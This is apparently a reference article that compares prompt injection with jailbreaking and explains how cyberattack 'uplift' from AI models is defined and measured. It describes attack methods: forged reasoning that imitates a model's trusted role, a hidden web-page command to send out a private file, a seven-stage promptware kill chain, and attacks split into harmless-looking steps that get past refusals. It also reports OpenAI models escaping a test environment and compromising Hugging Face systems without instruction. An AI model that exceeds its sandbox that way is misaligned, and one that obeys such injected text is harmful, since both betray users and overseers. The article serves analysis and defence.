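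The requests were the 313 in StrongREJECT, a public test. Without forged reasoning, attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. These included standard jailbreaks, whose success rates Ye and colleagues took from OpenAI's reports. With forged reasoning, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time against three versions of GPT-5. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

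Ye and colleagues then had another language model rewrite each forgery, keeping the argument but removing the wording typical of the target's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, though a human reader would find the two versions much the same.

The researchers built probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate what role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In one test conversation, text in the style of reasoning scored 85% as the model's own reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with tags that attributed everything to the user. In the attacks, the forged reasoning scored 79%, higher than the model's genuine reasoning (68%). The forged reasoning scored 29% after it was rewritten.

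The paper's best-known result, the fall from 61% to 10%, comes from tests in which the user was the attacker and wanted forbidden content. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", described these results as jailbreaks when he discussed the paper in June 2026. Ye and colleagues call them prompt injection because the forgery imitates a more trusted role, though they note that chat jailbreaking in general is a broader category.

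Another of their experiments is an indirect injection by any definition. An agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was the same in all 1,000 attempts, but the text around it varied and sometimes included a claim that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the probes gave the command the lowest scores as user text, and in 70% of those where they gave it the highest.

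The results support David C's view that the boundary is missing inside the model as well as in the prompt. They also suggest that a model can score well on an injection test by recognising familiar attacks, without being able to tell who wrote what. However, the evidence is limited because rewriting a passage may change more than its style, and the probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues are less pessimistic than David C and treat a clean internal separation of roles as an open research problem.

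### How standards bodies and developers classify the two

In 2025 documents, OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that ranks software risks, counts jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, but NIST does not. Secondary accounts contradict each other about the two organizations' positions.

NIST's glossary entry for *prompt injection* closely follows Willison's test: the attack exploits the joining of untrusted input with a prompt from a "higher-trust party such as the application designer". NIST's full taxonomy treats jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as two kinds of direct prompting attack. In a direct injection, the main user's instructions are added to more trusted ones. The taxonomy defines a jailbreak by its aim and a direct injection by its method, so an attack can be both. Indirect prompt injection is a separate class because a third party carries it out.

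The taxonomy doesn't apply this scheme consistently. In its advice on defending against direct prompting attacks, it often uses "direct prompt injection" for all of them. It also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection, even though its own definition makes every jailbreak direct. An earlier edition by Vassilev and colleagues covered jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification at the time. Summaries based on that edition, or on the looser passages of the current one, could easily credit NIST with a view that its current definitions don't support.

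OWASP's entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers any prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, even if people cannot see the text. It classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker gets the model to disregard its safety rules entirely. OWASP published a new edition of its list in August 2026. Prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Akamai reports that the new entry defines the attack surface more widely.

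**MITRE ATLAS** is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. According to the company Pillar Security, ATLAS, like OWASP, classes jailbreaking (AML.T0054) as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security sees some logic in this, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input, but thinks it hides differences that matter when choosing defences.

Companies that build agents tend to use "prompt injection" for the indirect kind. In an October 2025 post quoted by Willison, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described it as attackers hiding malicious instructions "in websites, emails, or other sources" to trick an agent. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which Willison also quotes, refers to pop-ups, hidden text and other elements in an agent's environment that are meant to divert the model from what the user asked for. Neither description covers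 a user who overrides an application's instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as distinct techniques, each of which can help the other succeed.

### Injection as entry, jailbreaking as privilege

Brodt and colleagues make injection and jailbreaking successive steps in one attack. They argue that "prompt injection" has become a label for too many things, and propose the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model. They describe such an attack as a kill chain, the security term for the sequence of stages an attacker goes through:

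1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context. This is prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. This is jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the prompt gets the model to find out what it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive in the application's memory or stored documents.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends the compromised application new instructions.
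6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as data or money.

In ordinary computing, privilege escalation means gaining the rights of a more powerful account. A language model has no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues define privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities that its training or system prompt restricts. This makes their idea of a jailbreak broader than Willison's, which covers only bypassing safety filters built into the model.

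An attacker who injects a request the model would normally carry out, like the salesperson's request to be listed first, doesn't need a jailbreak. Using a web page to get an assistant to write malware takes both an injection and a jailbreak.

The paper examines 36 studies and incidents, of which at least 21 went through four or more stages according to its abstract, but at least 15 according to its introduction. Since Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, neither figure shows how common such attacks are. Their division is still useful for analysis because it separates getting text in front of a model from getting the model to break a rule.

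### Six cases under four schemes

If a scheme does not explicitly cover a case, the entry in this table is an inference from the scheme's definitions. The OWASP column follows the 2025 edition.

| Case | Willison | NIST | OWASP | Brodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a model with no system prompt into giving forbidden help | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, and so also prompt injection | Direct injection, then jailbreak |
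| A customer talks a shop's chatbot into a discount that its system prompt forbids | Prompt injection | Direct prompt injection, and arguably a jailbreak | Prompt injection | Direct injection, then jailbreak |
| A salesperson's email gets an assistant to list it first | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Indirect injection only |
| Hidden text on a web page gets an assistant to write malware | Both | Indirect prompt injection that carries a jailbreak | Both | Indirect injection, then jailbreak |
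| Release notes accidentally turn a chatbot into a gerbil | Accidental prompt injection | Neither, because nobody attacked | Prompt injection | Neither, because nobody attacked |
| An assistant reads a hostile email and ignores its instructions | Failed attempt | Failed attempt | Neither, because the model's behaviour did not change | Injection succeeded, but the attack went no further |

The four schemes agree most on the salesperson's email, which they all classify as prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. If Pillar Security's account is right, MITRE ATLAS would classify the first case as OWASP does. OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions fit the email and the malicious web page, but not the first two cases, where the user is the attacker.

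The shop's chatbot is harder to classify. No safety training has failed, and an unauthorised discount harms only the shop. But NIST includes system prompts among the technical restrictions an attacker can get around, so the case arguably meets its definition of a jailbreak. A company that counts jailbreaks this way could report a large number even if none of its models had produced dangerous content.

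The last case affects measurement. A tester who follows Brodt and colleagues would record a successful injection whenever hostile text reaches the model, while one who follows OWASP would record one only if the model's behaviour changed. The two testers could report very different success rates for the same application.

### Whether the distinction matters

The main argument for keeping the terms apart is that the attacks involve different attackers and victims. According to Zhou and colleagues, jailbreak researchers assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while prompt injection researchers assume a malicious third party and a harmless user. This difference affects how developers should respond. NIST suggests that they may ban users who appear to be attacking a model directly, but banning the user after an indirect injection would punish the victim.

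The remedies differ too. Willison warned against buying a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. It might catch someone who asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a grandmother's bedtime story, but miss an email that asks the assistant to forward sales figures, because that request looks harmless. OWASP also recommends different measures, although it classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* says that safeguards in system prompts and input handling can reduce injection, while preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

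Designers can also limit the damage from an injection without making the model any harder to fool. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", which Willison endorsed with some reservations in November 2025, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three if it can send mail, so a person should have to approve its actions. The rule would do little against a user who wants instructions for making a weapon, because the model's answer is itself the harm.

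In March 2024, Willison also argued that prompt injection was far more serious than jailbreaking, because the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. At the time, Willison knew of no real crime that a jailbreak had made possible. The argument is weaker now that models can do much more to help an attacker, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that at least one government takes jailbreaks very seriously. Whichever attack is worse, the two still differ in who the attacker and victim are.

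The argument for treating jailbreaks and prompt injection as a single category starts from the fact that both exploit the lack of any reliable way to enforce the order of authority within a prompt. Ye and colleagues found that text imitating a trusted role could get a model to give forbidden answers in a chat and get an agent to send out a private file. If one flaw explains both results, fixing it would reduce both problems.

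In October 2025, researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. As Willison reports, they used the same general methods on both kinds and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12.

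For direct attacks, treating jailbreaks and prompt injection as one category also avoids pointless argument. When a user gets a chatbot to break a rule, an outsider often cannot tell whether the rule came from the model's training or from the system prompt, and so cannot apply Willison's distinction. Brodt and colleagues, who do separate the terms, admit that the boundary is often ill-defined.

The shared weakness does not explain every jailbreak. Ye and colleagues studied only jailbreaks that imitate a trusted role. A user can also persuade a model with a false story about why the request is harmless, and the model could believe it even if it knows exactly who is speaking. Better separation of roles would protect the manager from the salesperson's email, but it would not help the assistant judge whether the manager's own request is safe to grant.

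## What uplift means

Uplift is the difference between what someone can do with a model and what the same person could do without it. A jailbreak can get a forbidden answer out of a model and still provide no uplift, if the user could have found the same answer in a textbook or got it from another company's model. Many disagreements about uplift arise because people describe what someone can do with the model but don't state what that person could do without it.

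### The formula

The simplest measure subtracts one probability from another:

Uplift = P(success with the model and existing tools) − P(success with existing tools alone)

The baseline for measuring uplift is the software, information and other models that the attacker already has. If 30 out of 100 people complete a task with the new model, and 10 out of 100 similar people complete it without the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Both groups can use the existing tools, because an attacker who gets a new model can still use a search engine. Uplift is negative if the model misleads people more than it helps them.

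Time and cost have equivalents:

Time saved = time with existing tools alone − time with the model and existing tools

Cost saved = cost with existing tools alone − cost with the model and existing tools

Companies that put numbers on uplift have tended to use ratios. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The AI company Magic's danger threshold covers models that cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. In 2023 OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but later dropped the figure without a known explanation.

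These measures can disagree. A model may save weeks of work for an expert who would certainly have succeeded without it, but it can't raise that expert's probability of success. For a novice who would never have succeeded without the model, the time saved is undefined because there is no finishing time to compare with. Probability of success is therefore usually the better measure for novices, and time or cost is usually better for experts.

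### One model, four baselines

In an invented example, novices each have one week to copy the membership list from a replica of a library's computer system. With a new model, 60% succeed, and adding older tools does not change that figure.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no web search | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Web search | 15% | 60% | 45 points |
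| Last year's models | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Rival companies' current models | 60% | 60% | None |

A critic could accurately report from the first row that the model makes novices 12 times as likely to succeed, while the developer could accurately report no uplift from the last row.

The baseline also changes over time. IT Brief reports that Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, as an example when explaining how it scores the capability a jailbreak adds. A model that found the flaw before it was public would have given attackers a major advantage, but a model that finds it today adds nothing, because ordinary scanners and existing models can find it too.

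Some developers fix the baseline at a past date. For known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons of the same kinds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline shows how much AI has added in total since that date, but not what withdrawing one model today would achieve.

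Neither document sets a date for cyberattacks. Doing so would be awkward because the targets change along with the tools. Hacking tools from 2021 would mostly exploit flaws that careful owners have since patched.

### What a claim of uplift has to specify

A claim of uplift has to specify who receives the help as well as the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, found in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that its members' policies mostly concern low-skilled attackers. The policies generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although such groups may be able to do the most harm. Some policies don't specify the attacker's skill. Jackson and colleagues warn that developers may then test a model without expert users and underestimate how much it could help experts.

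The number of people a model helps matters as well as their skill. If 100,000 novices each become 0.1 percentage points more likely to succeed, we would expect 100 more successful attacks, but a trial with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss the effect. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to compare this cumulative uplift with a large gain for a single attacker.

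A claim of uplift also has to identify the task, because an attack has several stages and the attacker usually has to get through all of them. If the stages are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an attack has an easy stage that succeeds 90% of the time and a hard one that succeeds 5% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 4.5% of the time. A model that makes the easy stage certain to succeed raises the overall chance only to 5%, while one that raises the hard stage to 50% raises it to 45%.

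In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for bottlenecks in cyberattacks. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical sequences of stages. At each stage, they consider how much time, effort and knowledge an attacker normally needs, and how hard the attack is to repeat on a larger scale. They suggest that defenders could track these requirements for a set of attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. They concluded that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected other stages where AI could help, such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in.

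Finally, researchers should state whether a claim of uplift subtracts what defenders gain from the model. In the invented example, the library's system stays the same whether or not the novice has the model. Outside a test, the library's staff or its software supplier may have the model too. *The Defender's Window*, a paper from the security consultancy LRQA, describes how Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that attackers were preparing to use. SQLite's maintainers patched it before the attack. Even if an attacker's model had been excellent at exploiting that flaw, it might have been useless by the time the attacker tried.

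"With the model" can mean that one attacker has it or that everyone does. The first meaning is easier to test, but the second is closer to a public release. Few people try to subtract defenders' gains from attackers' uplift, because there is no common unit for a patched flaw and a stolen list. LRQA analyses the two separately. Anthropic's policy requires the company to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and then explain whether the benefits justify it.

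The comparison also depends on timing. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. If that's right, the same model's net uplift could favour defenders this year and attackers later.

### Capability uplift and throughput uplift

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can help attackers. **Capability uplift** improves people's skills, so that more of them can carry out sophisticated attacks. For example, a novice might become able to write a convincing fake email in Japanese. **Throughput uplift** makes attacks faster or larger in scale, as when a fluent fraudster who used to write 20 such emails a day now sends 2,000.

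The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Capability uplift mainly raises the chance of success, while throughput uplift raises the number of attempts. The basic formula measures only the chance of success, so a trial in which everyone attempts one task could show no uplift from a model that lets a criminal attack a hundred companies instead of one.

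In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, without enabling disruptive change. They had tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of their 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest. That judgement is now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

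Rodriguez and colleagues list autonomous systems as a separate source of risk, and the concept of uplift fits them badly. Uplift compares a person's abilities with and without help. If the person only has to name a target and the model does the rest, a novice and an expert would have about the same chance of success, and the novice's uplift would nearly equal the model's own success rate. In that case it's simpler to report the success rate.

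The concept of uplift fits even worse when nobody intends an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. We can still ask how much the models' existence raised the chance of the break-in, but no attacker became more capable. OpenAI now plans separately for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and it built a set of safeguards against each for Astra.

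### How developers set their thresholds

Large AI developers publish policies that name the capability levels at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the cyber thresholds in these policies are mostly variations on two types. The first measures uplift, and a model reaches it when it significantly helps people with little expertise conduct sophisticated attacks. The second measures autonomy rather than uplift, and a model reaches it when it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

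The table compares several of these thresholds. The ones from Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are as of January 2026. Several mention a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Developer and level | What the model must do | For whom | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Small organisations | Not stated |
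| OpenAI, tier 3 | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets | Nobody, as the model works alone | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon | Help discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Other publicly available research or tools |
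| Microsoft, high | Give "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low- to medium-skilled attackers | Not stated |
| Meta, first outcome | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish | Nobody, as the attack is automated | Black-market prices, or the time needed |

OpenAI's two upper tiers closely match the High and Critical levels in its older internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under that policy, the company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones.

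OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how a developer applies such a threshold. The company had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI tightened security at once, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra met the threshold. It did not need to compare Astra with search engines or rival models, because the Critical threshold describes what a model can do rather than what it adds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, so the thresholds may soon change.

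The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 sets no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and the Frontier Model Forum's report still gives that wording. Anthropic now covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law. According to Jackson and colleagues, the framework sorts cyber risks into tiers and takes into account how novel, persistent and automated an attack is.

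Google DeepMind's threshold is unusual because it refers to expected harm, which combines how likely attacks are with how much damage they do, so it can include both capability and throughput uplift. But the threshold doesn't specify how much uplift is "sufficient", and other companies' policies have the same problem with "significant", "material" and "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement, which makes it hard to compare one company's decisions with another's. Jackson and colleagues argue that such vague words would allow thresholds to shift as models improve, and would prefer thresholds based on explicit probabilities.

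Magic's policy gives an example of a more precise threshold. One of its conditions is that a talented computer science undergraduate, with the model's help, three months and $1 million of computing power, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This specifies the person, the task and the resources, but "substantial" is vague, and the condition doesn't subtract what the student could do without the model.

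### How governments and practitioners use the idea

Government rules tend to be about how much harm a model could contribute to, and often don't specify what the model should be compared with. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments set out to define the point at which the risks from advanced AI would be "severe without appropriate mitigations". This threshold is based on total risk, regardless of what other models can do.

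OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by increasing the impact those actors can achieve. Lowering barriers resembles capability uplift, and increasing impact could cover throughput uplift too. Both are changes from a baseline, which the definition doesn't specify.

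The framework also covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. On an ordinary reading, a model could materially contribute to an attack even if another model would have helped the attacker just as much. A company could therefore find that its model provides no uplift over rival models and still have to manage the risk.

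The UK AI Security Institute compares jailbroken models with similar ones that have no safeguards. This shows how much of a model's ability the safeguards fail to hold back, but not whether an attacker needed the model. In the United States, the letter to the Commerce Department about the June order raised the question of whether the worrying capability was unique to one model, which made rival models part of the baseline.

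LRQA, which helps defend companies, treats attackers' uplift as a change in who might attack an organisation. It thinks skilled groups, such as state-sponsored hackers and established ransomware gangs, are only becoming somewhat more efficient at things they could already do. It sees a larger change among fraudsters, low-level criminals and disgruntled insiders, who can now attempt attacks that were beyond them. LRQA concludes that small and medium-sized organisations face a bigger change than the largest firms, because weaknesses that used to be too much trouble to exploit are now worth an attacker's time.

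As evidence, LRQA cites ten operations that OpenAI disrupted and described in June 2025, which LRQA calls mostly opportunistic. This is suggestive, but skilled attackers are better at hiding, so the operations OpenAI caught probably understate how much its models have helped the most skilled attackers.

### The argument from what other models can do

In the last row of the invented example, the new model gave no uplift because rival models were just as good. Developers and their defenders sometimes conclude that releasing such a model adds no risk, and an open letter in the dispute over Fable 5 denied that the model gave "unique" uplift. Written out, the argument has three premises:

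1. Releasing a model adds risk only if it makes attackers more likely to succeed, or makes attacks faster, cheaper or more numerous, than they would be without that release.
2. Attackers who cannot use this model can and will use a rival's.
3. The rival's model would help them just as much.

If all three are true, withholding the model would not make attackers less capable, and it would deprive defenders of a useful tool. This conclusion follows from the definition of uplift, so anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the premises or argue that uplift is the wrong thing to measure.

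Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis and allows itself to use it under certain conditions. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The conditions require Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from everyone else's models. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, as well as its executives.

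Jackson and colleagues object that comparing each model with earlier AI, instead of with people who have no AI, can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. Suppose every new model raises novices' chance of success by 5 percentage points over its best rival, and every developer calls this negligible. After ten releases, the chance has risen by 50 points, though no company has reported a significant increase.

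A defender of the argument can reply that a model that adds no risk is not a small step, and that any number of such models together still add none. This reply works when the rival's model is already out and cannot be withdrawn. It fails if two companies are about to release equally good models at the same time. Each can correctly predict that holding back alone would change nothing, because the other will go ahead. But if both held back, attackers would have only last year's models, and in the invented example their chance of success would be 50% instead of 60%. The two releases together therefore add 10 percentage points of risk, even though neither adds any if the other goes ahead.

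Measuring against a fixed baseline as well as against current rivals would show the accumulated change. It wouldn't settle what a single company should do about it, since that company may be unable to stop the others. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem and thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to oversee all the leading developers.

**Speed and reliability.** One success by a rival's model on the same task is weak evidence that it is equally useful, though people often use such a success to support the third premise. If one model succeeds in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, the weaker model needs 22 independent attempts to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Each failure costs money and, against a real target, may alert the defenders.

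OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It found that Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. Comparing only whether each model could ever exploit such a flaw might have missed most of the improvement.

A defender of the argument can meet this objection by requiring that the rival's model be equally fast, cheap and reliable. The third premise then becomes much harder to establish, and it may be true for some users but false for others. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations. LRQA reports that publicly available models can do much of what Mythos Preview can, but adds that this takes "the right expertise". An expert might therefore get little uplift from Mythos Preview, while a novice, who could not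 get the same results from a weaker model, might get a great deal.

The second premise leaves out the safeguards on other companies' models. An attacker with an ordinary account may get much less from those models than published test results suggest. The results for Astra, for example, come from a version with the special access that OpenAI gives to defenders. A fair baseline would be what attackers can obtain from the rival's model, taking into account the effort needed to get past its safeguards. By that standard, a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if its safeguards are weaker.

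Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and a government that can regulate all AI companies may be able to avoid risks that a single company can't. The appropriate baseline therefore depends on who is making the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model may reasonably take its rivals' models as given, but a government setting rules for the whole industry has less reason to.

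The reply is that some rival models cannot be restricted. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a government may have no authority over a foreign developer. LRQA expects the capabilities Mythos Preview had in April 2026 to be available within a year or two to anyone with the budget to run them. If so, restrictions on the leading models can only delay attackers. The value of that delay depends on how many vulnerabilities defenders fix in the meantime, which cannot be measured by comparing two models.

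## How uplift has been measured

Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing a group that uses a model with one that doesn't, because one person can't attempt an unfamiliar task for the first time both with and without a model. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly choose who may use AI, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill and motivation. Trials are slow and expensive, and some are impossible because spy agencies won't provide their hackers as participants. Researchers have therefore also examined the code that models write, asked experts to turn test scores into estimates of damage, and compared teams in a hacking competition.

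### RAND's trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people, half of them with access to AI and the rest without, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants included novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity.

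The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. The participants with AI used models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, the share of participants who finished was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND describes its estimates for finishing the chains as generally statistically insignificant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced such gaps.

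An invented example shows how a gap of 18 percentage points can be inconclusive. Suppose 38% of 39 novices with AI finish, compared with 20% of 39 novices without it, a difference of about seven people. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true effect in 95% of such trials, runs from about −2 to +38 points. This range includes both no effect and a near tripling of the success rate. The contrast between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it compares two uncertain gaps. Aguirre and colleagues say only that it may reflect the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies, in which AI helps less skilled people most.

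Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so the models gave little uplift for completing attacks of that difficulty. But completion rates don't measure partial progress, so a model that got people most of the way through a chain would get the same result as one that didn't help at all.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave novices basic skills, motivation to continue, or both, but did not help equally with every task. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices learning to play capture-the-flag, similarly found that AI agents made it easier to get started by giving newcomers a structured orientation. Onboarding may increase the number of people who attempt attacks, even if it doesn't get them through the hardest stage.

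Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although these differences were not significant either. The times leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, they lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison understates how much AI helped.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

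### The same exercises with a coding agent

A chatbot tells a person what to type, while an agent runs commands itself, reads the results and tries again. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung. People in the trial had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges.

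RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not test whether novices could, and some novices might give up during installation. Both the models and the way they were used changed between the two studies, so the results don't show how much each contributed. An agent built on the August 2025 models might already have beaten the people using those models as chatbots.

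In one case, a model used progress another model had already made against a target, which saved time and money. RAND sees this as a danger for organisations that only partly repair a system after a break-in. It is also a problem for testers, because traces left by one run can make the next model look better than it is.

RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026. The follow-up, published on June 25, describes what AI could do in April, so the trial's main finding was out of date before it was published. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have more than tripled between August 2025 and April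 2026.

In those eight months, the harder challenges went from too difficult to measure uplift well to too easy. Once an agent solves everything, the measured uplift depends only on how often people without AI fail. Sperisen and colleagues think such exercises may be nearing the end of their usefulness, and that tests will need defenders who notice and respond to attacks. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult simulated network the UK institute had built.

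### Tasks split into harmless requests

A script kiddie is a low-skilled attacker who relies on tools written by other people. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested whether models from mid-2025 would write such tools for someone who never revealed their overall aim. They devised eight tasks that a novice might realistically attempt, covering five tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They split each task into steps that look harmless individually, had experts check that the steps were feasible, and put the requests to 10 models.

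The models rarely refused when asked one step at a time, even though they identified the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most wrote functionally complete code, and the code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was closest to ready for use.

Those results measure what models produce, not whether people succeed with it. In this test, the researchers had divided the attack into the right steps themselves, which requires knowing a good deal about the attack already.

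Che and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which 38 human novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those who had code from a model got an average of 0.88 steps further than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. These results are better evidence of uplift than RAND's completion rates, though a novice who gets one step further may still not complete an attack.

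A second analysis, which combined separate results from each task, estimated a 59% chance that a novice with the code would outperform one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only eight tasks to combine.

Among novices who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time even without help.

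### From benchmark scores to expected damage

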